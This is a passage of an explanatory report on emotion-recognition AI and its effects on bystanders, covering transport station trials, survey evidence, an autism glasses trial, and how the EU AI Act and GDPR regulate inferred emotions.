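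Most alerts about rare distress would be false, so this harm should have many chances to occur, but documented examples are scarce. A partial example comes from iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded system meant to detect lies from travellers' faces. In 2019 a reporter for The Intercept took its test at the Serbian-Hungarian border and answered honestly, but the system classified 4 of the 16 answers as false. The reporter suffered no consequences, so the case documents a wrong reading but not any resulting harm.

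*Ethical considerations in emotion recognition technologies* (Katirai, 2023) reviewed 43 articles and found wide concern about biased and unfair outcomes, such as people losing access to services they need. One reason is that a biased system can look neutral because its output looks scientific. The review collects ethical concerns and doesn't count incidents, so it shows how people could be harmed but not how often they are.

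### The station trials in London and elsewhere

The best-known British example is a trial at Willesden Green, a London Underground station, but it involved less emotion analysis than some accounts suggest. From October 2022 to September 2023, Transport for London (TfL) used the station's existing cameras to alert staff to incidents. The list of what the software looked for in TfL's *Smart Stations Willesden Green Station End of PoC Review* includes wheelchairs, weapons, people on the track and fare evasion, but not emotions. The cameras had no microphones, and TfL ruled out face recognition.

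The closest item was "acts of aggression". TfL gave up on detecting these directly, partly because of the training data it would have needed, and had the software detect raised arms instead, which are common in aggressive behaviour. Frightened staff could also raise their arms to call for help. The system produced 66 such alerts, some of them triggered by staff testing it, and the station had no reported workplace violence during the trial.

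Other alerts came closer to judging someone's state of mind, without using the face. The system flagged people who sat on a bench for more than 10 minutes (1,953 alerts) or stood over the yellow line for more than 30 seconds (2,194). TfL based some of these time limits on past behaviour linked to suicide attempts. Most people who sit on a station bench for ten minutes are presumably waiting for someone, so nearly all the bench alerts must have been false if read as signs of despair. But a poor signal can be acceptable when the response is mild, and staff often just announced that customers should step back from the line, which does little harm to anyone and might save a life. The system also detected several people who had fallen and needed help.

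More worryingly, the trial's privacy rules soon changed. TfL began by blurring every face and keeping images for 14 days. When it extended the trial after six months, it unblurred the faces of suspected fare evaders and asked for a way to keep images of repeat offenders for longer. Earlier, the software had flagged small children walking through the gates with their parents as fare evaders, until TfL set it to ignore people shorter than the gate.

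*Network Rail denies using AI cameras to detect passengers’ emotions* (Lancefield, 2024) reports on documents about a separate pilot that Network Rail, which runs much of Britain's railway infrastructure, began in 2022. Cameras photographed passengers at ticket barriers at stations including London Euston, Leeds and Reading, and Amazon's Rekognition software analysed the pictures. The documents describe a system able to assess whether someone was happy, sad or angry, and suggest using this to "measure satisfaction" and to increase income from advertising and shops.

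Network Rail said that it never analysed emotions and had stopped recording passengers' age range and gender. Big Brother Watch's *UK train stations trialled Amazon emotion detection that could feed you adverts* (2024) says that some stations did analyse emotions. The campaign group obtained documents about the trials and complained to the UK's data protection regulator. The documents show that Network Rail considered analysing emotions from passengers' faces, but they don't establish whether any passenger's emotions were ever scored.

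Later writers have confused the two trials. Uguz (2025), in *How AI-Powered Emotional Surveillance Can Threaten Personal Autonomy and Democracy*, describes the TfL trial as emotional surveillance meant partly to measure satisfaction and attract advertisers, but those aims appear in Network Rail's documents, not in TfL's report. The newest trial at TfL stations, which TfL's *British Transport Police trialling live facial recognition at Transport for London stations* (2026) announced in August, has a different stated purpose, which is to find people on police watchlists.

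### Exposing a true feeling

Better technology would reduce the harm from wrong readings but make this second harm worse. Suppose Ben really was anxious at lunch because he was waiting for the result of a biopsy. When his manager kindly asks what's wrong, he has to either lie or reveal that he may be ill. The same could happen to a woman who has had a miscarriage and wants to get through the day without talking about it, or to someone whose fear would reveal that they are in danger.

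Roemmich and Andalibi, in *Emotion Inferences in the Workplace and Healthcare*, write that emotional privacy lets people keep a feeling to themselves, share it only with those close to them, show it in a crowd without being recognised, or limit what others know about it. They argue that people need this control to form close relationships and to stay free from manipulation. A sensor can take all four options away from bystanders, and it takes away more of them as it becomes more accurate.

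The evidence for this harm consists of arguments and of studies that ask people how they would feel. Roemmich and Andalibi cite interviews in which people compared inferences about their emotions to information about their mental health. The footage that workers in Nairobi described seeing is a documented exposure of private life, but it showed bodies and homes, not emotion readings.

Developers may protect the data used to infer emotions but not the inferred emotions themselves. Chowdhary (2025) reviewed privacy research on emotion AI and found that most papers treated the input, such as video, as sensitive, but very few treated the inferred emotion that way. A developer who follows those papers might encrypt the video of Ben's face and store "Ben is anxious" as ordinary text.

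### Discrimination at work and in insurance

An employer could use an emotion label to decide whom to hire or promote, and an insurer could use one to set a premium. This would be unfair to individuals even if the system made mistakes equally often with every group. If it makes more mistakes with one group, a neutral-sounding rule based on its labels will also disadvantage that group.

The best evidence on this point is Lauren Rhue's *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions* (2018), which tested two commercial services on photographs of professional basketball players. Face++ rated Black players as angrier than white players even when they smiled to the same degree. Microsoft's service rated Black players as more contemptuous when their expressions were ambiguous, though the gap disappeared as the smiles grew wider. Both results are old, and current models may do better or worse.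 The results are also only ratings of photographs, so they don't show that anyone lost a job because of them.

Even a moderate gap in error rates between groups can matter. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 20% of the people who are fine in one group and 30% in another. With 950 such people in each group, the first would get 190 false alerts and the second 285, which is 50% more for the same behaviour.

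At work, the evidence is mostly about what workers fear. *Emotion AI At Work* (Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi, 2023) studied workers' perceptions and identified risks to their reputation, relationships, autonomy and mental health. In insurance, there is little evidence of anything beyond commercial interest. *Emotional AI, soft biometrics and the surveillance of emotional life* (McStay, 2020) says car insurers could use data about drivers' reactions to judge risk, and its interviewees included a well-known insurance company. There seems to be no public case of an insurer raising someone's premium because of an emotion reading, let alone one from another person's device.

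### Control by a partner or relative

In a home, the person who reads the data may be the one the bystander most needs to hide feelings from. For example, a man who controls the account for the family's smart speaker might read in its log that his wife sounded cheerful on the phone at six and tense when he came home at seven, and demand an explanation for both. If she says she was just tired, he might believe the log instead. If a woman is planning to leave a violent partner, her safety may depend on seeming normal until she has gone.

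This is a strong argument, though not a documented case. Abusive partners already misuse phones and location trackers, and a home device can build an emotional baseline for each person in the family. Asking the account holder to delete the log would only draw attention to it.

Relatives may also get the data through the courts. Jeremy Gillula of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, told McStay in an interview that he worried emotion data might be subpoenaed in a divorce. Either side could then cite months of a spouse's supposed moods as evidence about the marriage.

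Monitoring by parents is harder to judge. A parent who wants to know whether a teenager is depressed may have good reason to look for signs, and may be right to act on them. But being in a bad mood without discussing it is an ordinary part of growing up, and a teenager loses that when they know the kitchen speaker reports every bad mood to their parents.

### The effort of masking

People who think a machine is judging their feelings may start to control their faces and voices. This harm can occur even if the machine reads them correctly and leaks nothing, or if its sensor doesn't work. CNIL makes a similar argument about smart glasses in general, warning that people who can never rule out being recorded may gradually come to censor themselves all the time.

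The Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW) predicts that employees will feign good cheer, students will hide their confusion and customers will smile for discounts. Uguz points to a trial in China in which thousands of schoolchildren wore headbands that measured their brain activity to detect who wasn't paying attention. This gave the children a reason to pay attention, or at least to pretend to. Workers told Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi about a similar pressure, and the researchers conclude that emotion AI can enforce the "emotional labor" employers expect, such as smiling while upset. The Japanese supermarkets that score their employees' smiles show that some employers do want to enforce it.

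Masking emotions can impair memory. In experiments that didn't involve AI, Jane Richards and James Gross (2000) found in *Emotion Regulation and Memory* that people who hid their emotional reactions while watching upsetting material later remembered fewer details of what they had heard. So employees who concentrate on looking calm in a meeting may take in less of it. Masking probably takes the most effort for people whose neutral expression looks stern to others, and for autistic people, many of whom already work hard to seem like everyone else.

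### What people say

Roemmich and Andalibi's survey is the most detailed study of how people judge emotion sensing. They asked American adults to imagine that a computer program was detecting their emotions from records of their daily activities, and to rate their comfort with this from 0 to 100. Each person rated 56 scenarios, one for each combination of two settings (work and healthcare), two kinds of data (speech or text, and images of the face) and 14 purposes.

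The researchers surveyed a representative sample of 300 people in October 2021 and, the following winter, another 385 who were people of colour, had experienced mental illness or belonged to a gender minority. Average comfort was about 32 at work and 50 in healthcare, almost identical in the two samples. Individual ratings varied widely (the standard deviation was about 32 points), so the healthcare average includes both people who welcomed the idea and people who hated it.

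Several things changed people's answers:

- **Data:** people were slightly more comfortable with analysis of speech or text than of their faces, by about 3 to 5 points.
- **Purpose at work:** compared with general insights into wellbeing, detecting a risk of harm to others raised comfort by 6 to 7 points. Judging an individual's mental health lowered it by 3 to 4 points, while doing so only for a group raised it by 2 to 3.
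- **Purpose in healthcare:** developing an automated therapist lowered comfort by about 8 points.
- **Trust and sensitivity:** people who trusted the employer or healthcare provider with sensitive information were much more comfortable, and those who considered emotional information especially sensitive were less so.

Trust mattered more than any of the purposes. In the representative sample, each extra point of trust in employers was associated with 0.54 points more comfort, so a 12-point difference in trust mattered about as much as the most popular purpose. This makes the result less encouraging for bystanders, who usually have no relationship with the device's maker. Roemmich and Andalibi also told participants to assume that they had consented and that nobody would pass the data on. Ben had neither assurance, and people in his position would probably be even less comfortable.

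McStay's survey shows that unease about emotion sensing is at least a decade old. The survey of 2,068 people in the UK in November 2015 covered five uses, including an outdoor advert that scans onlookers' faces and changes if they don't like it. On average, 50.6% were "not OK" with emotion detection in any form, 30.7% accepted it if it couldn't identify them, and 8.3% accepted it even when linked to their personal details. Among people aged 18 to 24, 31.4% rejected it outright, compared with 66.3% of those over 65. Even in the youngest group, only 13.7% accepted being identified.

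A more recent American study, the University of Michigan's *Feeling unheard* (2025), suggests that people are still largely uncomfortable with emotion-sensing AI. It surveyed nearly 600 people about its use in 11 settings, including public spaces, cars and children's toys. Comfort was low in all of them and highest in healthcare. People minded AI detecting happiness and surprise somewhat less than other emotions. People of colour were generally more comfortable than white people, but not in public spaces or job interviews, where a wrong reading could draw a guard's attention or lose someone a job.

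In CNIL's online survey of 2,128 French adults in January 2026, 67% said smart glasses were a risk to people's privacy. Their concerns included consent, deepfakes and what happens to the data. CNIL reported no question about emotions, so the figure shows distrust of cameras and microphones worn on the face rather than of emotion recognition.

| Survey | Does it ask about emotion sensing? | Does it cover bystanders? |
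|---|---|---|
| Roemmich and Andalibi | Yes | No, only workers and patients who have consented |
| McStay | Yes | Partly, in the question about adverts |
| University of Michigan | Yes | Partly, since public spaces are one of the settings |
| CNIL | No reported question | Yes, as people whom the glasses might record |

None of the four studies reports how people would feel if a friend's smart glasses inferred their mood over lunch. Comfort ratings are also a poor measure of harm, because someone can be uneasy about a harmless system or relaxed about a dangerous one, particularly if they have never seen either.

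### Glasses for autistic children

The best evidence of a benefit comes from Superpower Glass, the system that shows autistic children an emoji or a word for a relative's expression. Voss, Schwartz and colleagues tested it in a randomised trial with 71 children aged 6 to 12, all already receiving behavioural therapy (*Effect of Wearable Digital Intervention for Improving Socialization in Children With Autism Spectrum Disorder*, 2019). The researchers assigned 40 children to also use the glasses at home for 20 minutes four times a week over six weeks. The other 31 continued with therapy alone.

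The children with glasses improved by 4.58 points more than those without them on a standard measure of everyday social skills. The scale has a population average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so the difference was about 0.3 standard deviations, which is modest but could be noticeable to a family. Because the trial had four main measures, the researchers required a p-value below 0.0125 (0.05 ÷ 4) for each. The social skills result met that threshold, with a p-value of 0.005. The children with glasses also did better on the other three measures, but those results did not meet the threshold.

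The trial leaves some doubt about why the children improved. Parents rated their children's social skills and knew whether their child had the glasses, so hope may have influenced some ratings. The comparison group also had no substitute activity, and eighty minutes a week of playing with relatives and talking about feelings might help a child even if the emotion labels were often wrong. A trial in which some children wore glasses with the labels switched off could separate the effect of the labels from the effect of the activity.

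The labels may also mislead children. If a scowl often doesn't mean anger, a child who learns that it does will misread people more confidently than before. Katirai describes an early study in which health professionals worried that another aid, a smart "emo-mirror" that detects children's emotions, covered too few emotions and might make children uncomfortable.

No larger trial seems to have confirmed the 2019 result, and in 2023 Google stopped selling the glasses used in that trial. Consumer products such as the ALEYE wristband now use the same idea, but a six-week trial with children at home is weak evidence of how well an adult's wristband works in an office.

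The trial is close to an ideal case for bystanders, because the people whose faces the glasses read were mostly parents and siblings, who knew about the system and wanted the child to benefit. At school, the glasses would read the faces of classmates and teachers, whose families may know nothing about the system. The child wearing them would still benefit, but other people's children would bear part of the risk.

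### Blind users, drivers, patients and customers

The other benefits have weaker evidence, and the people who gain are often not the people who carry the risk.

| Use | Who gains | Who carries the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Describing expressions to blind people | The user, and often the conversation partner | The conversation partner |
| Monitoring drivers | The driver, passengers and other road users | Mainly the driver, especially an employee |
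| Monitoring care home residents | The resident and the carers | The resident, roommates and visitors |
| "Wellbeing" monitoring at work | Mainly the employer | Workers |
| Reading customers' reactions | Shops and advertisers | Customers and passers-by |

The argument for letting Ana's glasses interpret visible expressions if she can't read faces applies equally to a blind person, who can't see a colleague nod, frown or stop listening. CNIL acknowledges that makers promote smart glasses as an aid for people with visual or hearing disabilities. In 2022 Microsoft withdrew emotion detection from its general face analysis service but said it would keep using it in accessibility tools such as Seeing AI, its app for blind people. This distinction is sensible because it keeps the best-justified use and drops the ones that are hardest to defend. However, good trials of emotion descriptions for blind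 adults seem to be lacking, and a user who can't see a face can't easily tell when the description is wrong.

In cars, the safety case is strongest for drowsiness, because a camera can detect a driver's eyes closing and a false alarm usually causes only brief irritation. Anger is harder to detect, but Scientific American's *Your Boss Wants to Spy on Your Inner Feelings* reports that companies are testing or using systems that look for signs of aggressive driving. Katirai notes that supporters also want to monitor truck drivers' mental health. A warning inside the cab can protect everyone on the road. That benefit seldom depends on keeping a record for the driver's employer, which mostly creates a risk for the driver.

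Care homes have a good reason to monitor residents who can't say how they feel. PainChek, an app for people with dementia, analyses a short video of the face and combines it with a carer's checklist to estimate pain. Residents gain a great deal if it leads a nurse to notice untreated pain. They also bear the risk of missed pain, because busy staff might trust a low score over their own impression. But a camera that runs all day in a shared room also records roommates and visiting relatives, who get no treatment in return.

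Employers similarly justify monitoring by saying that it protects their staff. Katirai lists proposals to use it to safeguard workers' mental health, detect signs of harassment and raise productivity. *Emotion AI will not fix the workplace* (Interactions, 2025) argues that emotion AI often worsens the problems its supporters say it solves. The article makes an argument rather than reporting a trial, but its claim is consistent with Roemmich and Andalibi's survey, in which respondents reported low comfort even though many of the purposes implied a benefit to the people monitored. If workers hide their distress from the system, it can't identify those who need support.

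Shops and event organisers have the least at stake. Scientific American reports that the company Zenus analysed guests' faces and told Hilton Hotels that an event with puppies and ice cream had engaged people more than the open bar did. A total for the whole room probably harms nobody, and it may lead to better events. But the guests gain very little from the analysis, and Hilton could have learned much the same by asking them.

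## What does the EU AI Act forbid, and what does it require?

The EU's AI Act bans software that infers people's emotions at work and in education, and allows it under conditions almost everywhere else. Those conditions mostly apply to companies and public bodies, and someone who wears emotion-sensing glasses to a family dinner has no duties under the Act.

Three of the Act's rules concern emotion, and they apply to providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes.

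| Rule | What it covers | Who has to comply | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban, Article 5(1)(f) | Inferring emotions at work and in education | Providers and deployers | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to inform, Article 50(3) | Emotion recognition systems in use | Deployers | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk rules, Annex III | Most emotion recognition outside the ban | Mainly providers, also deployers | 2 December 2027 |

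In July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed several of the Act's deadlines. Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the law, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows that the ban on inferring emotions and the definitions behind it did not change. The last parts of the Act take effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026.

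### What counts as emotion recognition

Article 3(39) defines an emotion recognition system as one intended to identify or infer people's "emotions or intentions" from their biometric data. "Identify" refers to the emotion, so a system can meet the definition even if it doesn't identify the person.

Article 3(34) defines biometric data as personal data that results from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. Facial images and fingerprints are examples. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May for consultation, also include voice, gait, eye movements, heartbeats and the way someone types, so Ben's pulse and voice both qualify.

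The EU AI Act's definition of emotion recognition covers only inferences from biometric data, which doesn't include the content of what someone writes. Suppose Ben emails Ana that he is dreading Thursday, and software labels the email "anxious". The definition doesn't cover this if the software used only the email's words, but it would if the software inferred the label from the rhythm of his typing. The label could do Ben the same harm either way, so the definition is a poor guide to how much protection he needs.

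Recital 18, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, gives 11 examples of emotions, including happiness, anger, shame and excitement. Anxiety is not among them, but the list is not exhaustive, and the Commission's draft favours a broad reading. The draft also closes a loophole by treating a system that detects an "angry attitude" as one that detects anger.

Physical states such as pain and fatigue are not emotions under Recital 18. A camera that detects drowsiness in drivers is therefore not an emotion recognition system, and PainChek, an app that estimates pain in people with dementia, presumably isn't one either. The recital also excludes obvious expressions and gestures, such as a frown or a raised voice, as long as nobody uses them to infer an emotion. In the Commission's example, a broadcaster may track how often its news presenters smile at the camera.

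By that reasoning, the Mr. Smile system in Japan's Aeon supermarkets could measure how long employees smile without being an emotion recognition system. Rating the sincerity of the smiles looks much more like judging what employees feel, so an EU employer probably couldn't do it.

In Ben's case, glasses that show only "pulse 104" are probably outside the definition because they report a bodily measurement, while glasses that show "anxious" are inside it. A label such as "high arousal" is harder to classify because it describes the body but is close to excitement, which is on the recital's list. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, an analysis of the ban, notes that pain and fatigue also produce expressions that people can mistake for emotions. Regulators will have to decide many such cases individually.

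### The ban at work and in education

The ban applies only when four conditions hold at once:

1. Someone puts the system on the market, puts it into service for this purpose, or uses it.
2. The system infers a person's emotions, which the Commission takes to mean from biometric data.
3. This happens in the area of a workplace or an educational institution.
4. The system has no medical or safety reason that qualifies as an exception.

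Consent makes no difference. If Ben had signed a contract that let his employer analyse his mood, the ban would still apply.

The Commission's original 2021 proposal did not include this ban, as Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* notes. Two EU data protection bodies wanted a much wider ban. In a joint opinion, they called the use of AI to infer emotions "highly undesirable" and recommended prohibiting it, with exceptions for purposes such as health or research.

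Recital 44 gives two reasons for the narrower ban that became law. One is that the science is weak, since these systems are unreliable, not specific enough and hard to generalise. The other is the imbalance of power, because employees and students depend on the people who would be reading their emotions.

Only the imbalance of power explains why the ban is limited to work and education. Faces are as poor a guide to feelings in a shop as in an office, but shoppers, unlike employees, can usually leave. This distinction is reasonable for shops but works less well for care home residents or teenagers living with their parents, who can't easily leave either.

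The Commission has published non-binding guidelines on prohibited practices, which define workplaces and education broadly. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, "workplace" covers any physical or virtual space where people work, including hiring. Education covers every level and age, as well as admissions. The Dutch data protection authority includes home offices and online lessons. On these readings, a company may not analyse an applicant's emotions in a video interview, and a school may not analyse a pupil's emotions through a laptop at home.

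The guidelines keep the two exceptions narrow. Therapeutic uses qualify only if the product is a medical device with a CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that it meets EU requirements. General monitoring of wellbeing, stress or burnout does not qualify, which rules out most monitoring presented as care for staff. The safety exception covers protecting life and health, but not preventing theft or fraud. In both cases the employer must have an explicit need, limit how long the system runs, its scale and the people it covers, and use the data for no other purpose.

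An employer could argue that software meant to detect anger in truck drivers prevents crashes, and a warning inside the cab might pass the test if it worked well enough. Sending the same reading to the manager who decides on bonuses would not pass, because its purpose would not be to prevent crashes.

The maximum fine for a prohibited practice is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026). For large companies the higher figure applies, so the maximum is 7% of turnover once turnover exceeds €500 million (€35 million ÷ 0.07).

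### What the ban leaves unclear

The definition of an emotion recognition system covers "emotions or intentions", but the ban mentions only emotions. Taken literally, the ban doesn't cover software that monitors employees' faces in video calls to detect who intends to resign, an example given by the Future of Privacy Forum.

The Dutch authority reads the ban more broadly, as covering identifying as well as inferring, and intentions as well as emotions. In October 2024, it asked for comments on this interpretation. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, describes the ban in the same broad terms in its *Comments to Dutch DPA on Emotion Recognition Prohibition under EU AI Act* (2024).

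There are fair arguments for and against reading the ban to cover intentions as well as emotions. The lawmakers had a defined term that included intentions but did not use it in the ban, and a rule with such large fines should be read literally. On the other hand, one of the Commission's examples is a system that infers from voice or gestures that a student is furious and about to become violent, which is partly a prediction of what the student will do. The dispute probably matters less than it seems, because software that predicts a resignation from someone's face usually has to judge first whether the person is unhappy.

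It is also unclear whether the ban covers systems that infer emotions only as a side function, such as exam software that watches for cheating but also detects stress. Article 3(12) defines a system's intended purpose partly by the provider's advertising and instructions, so a company that advertises mood detection can hardly claim that it isn't one of the product's purposes. The ban's scope is less clear for a general AI model that can infer emotions from faces but isn't sold for that purpose. But the ban applies to use as well as sale, so an employer who asks such a model how each person in a meeting felt would probably violate it.

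A dispute over the definition of biometric data could affect all three rules. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, data is biometric only if it can identify someone uniquely. The Act's definition lacks this requirement, and the Commission applies this broader definition. But Recital 14 of the Act says the term should be interpreted "in the light of" the GDPR, and the Future of Privacy Forum thinks the Commission disregarded this. If a court preferred the GDPR's definition, many systems that read emotions without identifying anybody would fall outside the rules. The Commission's view fits the purpose of the ban better, since a manager in a small office can recognize the face on the screen without biometric identification.

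### High-risk systems

Most emotion recognition outside the ban is high-risk under Annex III, so companies may sell and use it only if they meet certain requirements. Providers must manage risks, use suitable training data and write technical documentation, and people must be able to oversee the system.

Risk management is the most useful of these requirements for bystanders. Article 9 covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and does not limit these to risks to the customer. Providers must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, so a maker of emotion-sensing glasses should expect some customers to wear them to work. Article 10 requires training data to suit the people on whom the system will be used, which could reduce errors that affect some groups more than others. But Article 9 lets a provider leave some risk in place if it is judged acceptable, and neither article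 requires anyone to ask bystanders what they would accept.

The Commission's draft gives examples of systems that would be high-risk:

- call centre software that judges from customers' voices whether they are happy or angry
- cameras that screen a concert audience and send guards to areas where the mood turns aggressive
- a smartwatch that monitors its wearer's mood
- police body cameras that flag an "aggressive posture"
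- a system that measures how players react to a video game

Several details in these examples favour bystanders. The call centre software is high-risk even if it never tries to identify the customer. The smartwatch is high-risk even if only the wearer sees the result, so Ana's glasses would be too, even if they showed "anxious" only to her. The concert organiser's system is also high-risk, although the guards see only the mood of a whole area, because it infers that mood by reading individuals.

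A provider can claim an exemption under Article 6(3) if its system poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider assesses this itself, documents the assessment and registers the system in an EU database. But a system that profiles people never qualifies. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate things such as a person's health, behaviour or performance at work. An assistant that files "Ben is anxious" under Ben's name almost certainly profiles him. Under the draft, a provider also can't avoid high-risk classification by splitting the work between linked agents, because the Commission assesses them together if their combined purpose is high-risk.

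General-purpose assistants are a harder case. A provider that presents a system as broadly applicable, without excluding high-risk uses, has to treat it as high-risk, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). This rule should cover an assistant in smart glasses that will answer any question about the people in view. But the rule also gives the maker a reason to write "not for emotion recognition" in the instructions and leave the ability in place. Authorities can investigate a misleading classification, but a private wearer who ignores the instructions breaks no rule of the Act.

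The high-risk duties for emotion recognition begin on 2 December 2027. For AI that is a safety component of a product under separate EU legislation, they begin on 2 August 2028. Systems already in service by the relevant date are covered only if their design later changes significantly. A wristband that reads other people's moods could therefore go on sale in 2026 and stay outside these duties for years. However, makers of AI wearables often update their software, and an update that significantly changed the design would end the exemption.

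### The duty to inform

For emotion recognition systems that the ban doesn't cover, Article 50(3) has required deployers since 2 August 2026 to tell people exposed to the system that it is operating. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's Q&A page *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

The duty to inform people also applies when a company analyses a recording later. If a shop ran emotion software on last month's security footage, it would have to inform the people filmed, most of whom it couldn't contact. A shop that might want to analyse its footage this way would need to tell customers before filming them.

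The European Commission approved the content of its guidelines on 20 July 2026. Its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explained that they would become applicable only on formal adoption, once all the translations were ready. They seem to have been adopted since. The Commission's download page, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on 5 November, describes them as adopted and offers 23 language versions, but gives no separate adoption date. The duty in Article 50 did not depend on their adoption, because the article applies directly.

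Deployers have some freedom in how they inform people. The law firm William Fry advises planning the disclosure at the design stage. Another firm, Stephenson Harwood, mentions standardised icons, provided that people will recognise them. National authorities do most of the enforcement. Slovenia's regulator, AKOS, has issued advice to deployers in *AI systems for biometric categorisation and emotion recognition*.

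The duty to inform people does not require their consent. A shop can meet it with a sign at the door and then analyse everyone who walks in, including people who object. The sign doesn't have to give the purpose. "Emotion recognition in use" could mean that the shop is choosing which advert to show or that a guard is deciding whom to follow, and a customer might well accept one use and refuse the other. Stephenson Harwood stresses that a notice does not by itself make the use lawful, so an employer can't get round the ban by putting up a sign in the office.

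### Private users and their bystanders

The Act's largest gap for bystanders is private use. Only deployers have a duty to inform people exposed to an emotion-sensing system. Article 3(4) excludes people who use AI in a personal, non-professional activity from the definition of a deployer, and Article 2(10) confirms that they have no deployer duties. When someone wears emotion-sensing glasses for personal use, the Act does not require the wearer or the manufacturer to tell the people nearby.

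There are good reasons for the exclusion, since few people would want inspectors checking how they use gadgets at home, and most couldn't carry out a company's duties. But it was easier to justify when emotion recognition needed a room full of equipment. It now leaves out the friends, relatives and strangers whom wearables are most likely to record.

The European Commission explains that use stops being personal when someone regularly earns money from it or does it as part of a job. A streamer who makes a living by filming strangers and showing viewers the strangers' supposed moods would therefore be a deployer. An employee who follows an employer's instructions is not a separate deployer, because the employer is responsible.

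Even where the three rules apply, they regulate the system that infers an emotion much more than what happens to the result. None of them specifically restricts who may receive a stored sentence such as "Ben is anxious". Data protection law covers this more fully.

Article 50(1) of the Act requires providers to design AI agents that talk to people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. Under the Commission's guidelines, an agent also has to disclose on whose behalf it is acting. If Ana's assistant chatted with the manager directly, the manager would at least know that software was involved, but Ben would not be informed. The rule doesn't cover a note that Ana herself sends.

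### Five cases

The table applies the rules to five situations in the EU. No court has decided any of them, so the answers are predictions.

| Case | Likely answer | Main reasons | Main doubts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's glasses label Ben "anxious" at lunch, and her assistant tells their manager | Banned if the employer supplied the glasses for work; uncertain if they are Ana's own | The label concerns a colleague and ends up in a work document, with no medical or safety reason | Whether lunch counts as work, and when private use becomes professional |
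| A shop camera reads customers but also captures staff | Allowed for customers, with notice; banned for staff | The ban protects people at work, not shoppers | Whether accidental readings of staff count |
| A meeting transcriber rates the participants' mood | Banned if it uses voices or faces; probably allowed if it uses only the words | An online meeting is a workplace, but written text is not biometric data | Whether a transcript of speech counts as written text |
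| A guest wears emotion-sensing glasses at a family dinner | Allowed, without notice | The use is personal and the home is not normally a workplace | A paid carer at the table, or a wearer who earns money from the footage |
| A car reads its passengers' emotions | Allowed in a private car; a taxi firm has to inform passengers; banned for employees on a work trip | The answer depends on who uses the car and why | Whether the system is a safety component under vehicle law |

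**Ana and Ben.** If the employer supplied the glasses, it is the deployer. Any argument that lunch is private would be weak, because Recital 44 refers to situations "related to" the workplace and the label ended up in a handover note. If Ana bought the glasses herself, her use at lunch was probably personal and became professional only when she asked for the note. By then the inference already existed as text. A regulator could treat the lunch and the note as one use of one system, which seems the more sensible reading, but the wording of the ban doesn't require it. The ban doesn't cover the manager's decision to act on the note, because the manager isn't using AI to infer anything.

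The Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices only briefly mention shops that use emotion recognition on customers while staff are also present. They advise ensuring that the shop tracks no employees and has sufficient safeguards. The system has to recognise staff in order to exclude them, and using face recognition for this would create a new privacy problem. Recognising uniforms would be better. The Commission's draft does not treat recognising clothes as biometric, so the software could discard anyone in a company jacket before it analyses faces. It would still analyse cleaners and delivery drivers in ordinary clothes, who are also at work. Call centres have the same difficulty, because the employee's voice is on the same recording as the customer's.

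Mood rating may be a side function of a transcriber that mainly writes minutes. There is some doubt about whether the ban covers side functions, but not much if the provider advertises the mood rating. It is harder to decide whether the ban covers analysis of the transcript, because the Commission's example of text outside the rules is typed, whereas a transcript comes from people's voices. Software that turns speech into text and then analyses only the text is probably outside the ban, because its emotional judgment no longer depends on how anyone sounded. A product that also uses pauses, pitch or volume is covered. Employees would find it hard to tell which kind their company had bought.

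**The family dinner** is the clearest of the five cases and the worst for bystanders. The outcome under the Act doesn't depend on whether the glasses are accurate, a child is at the table, or the wearer later shows the readings to an ex-partner's lawyer. From December 2027 the maker may have to consider such risks when it designs new models. The case is less clear if a paid carer is present, because the home is the carer's workplace. A family that employs the carer privately would probably still count as a personal user, but an agency that supplied the glasses to monitor the carer would not.

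**The car.** Most of the AI Act does not apply directly to high-risk safety components covered by the EU's separate safety legislation for motor vehicles. But the amended Article 6 states that convenience functions are not safety components, so a system that picks music to suit a passenger's mood would be an ordinary high-risk emotion recognition system. A private owner could use it without telling anyone, but a taxi firm would have to inform its passengers. If the system also reads the driver's mood, the firm has the same problem as the shop. It may still detect that the driver is falling asleep, because fatigue is not an emotion.

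## What do data protection law and the laws of other countries add?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts who may see the sentence "Ben is anxious" once software has written it, which the AI Act hardly does. The GDPR applies whenever an organisation collects, stores, uses or shares personal data, with or without AI, and it requires a legal basis for each use. Its main weakness for bystanders is that, like the AI Act, it exempts private users.

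### When a mood reading is personal data

The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, which includes opinions and guesses. In *Nowak* (2017), a trainee accountant in Ireland wanted to see his marked exam paper, and the EU's Court of Justice held that the examiner's comments were the trainee's personal data because they expressed an opinion of his performance. "Ben is anxious" is Ben's personal data for the same reason, even if it is wrong.

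Deciding whether a person is identifiable can be harder. A person is identifiable if anyone could identify them, including by singling them out of a group, by means reasonably likely to be used. A shop camera that produces only "customer at till 3, excited" has to film a face first, so the shop processes personal data at least briefly. Once the shop has deleted the image, the label alone may be anonymous, in which case the GDPR no longer applies to it.

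The same entry can be personal data for one holder and not for another, as the Court of Justice confirmed in *EDPS v SRB* (2025). The entry "Unknown face 17, pulse 104" is personal data on Ana's phone because she can add a name later. It may not be personal data for an analytics company that receives only that text and can't link it to a face.

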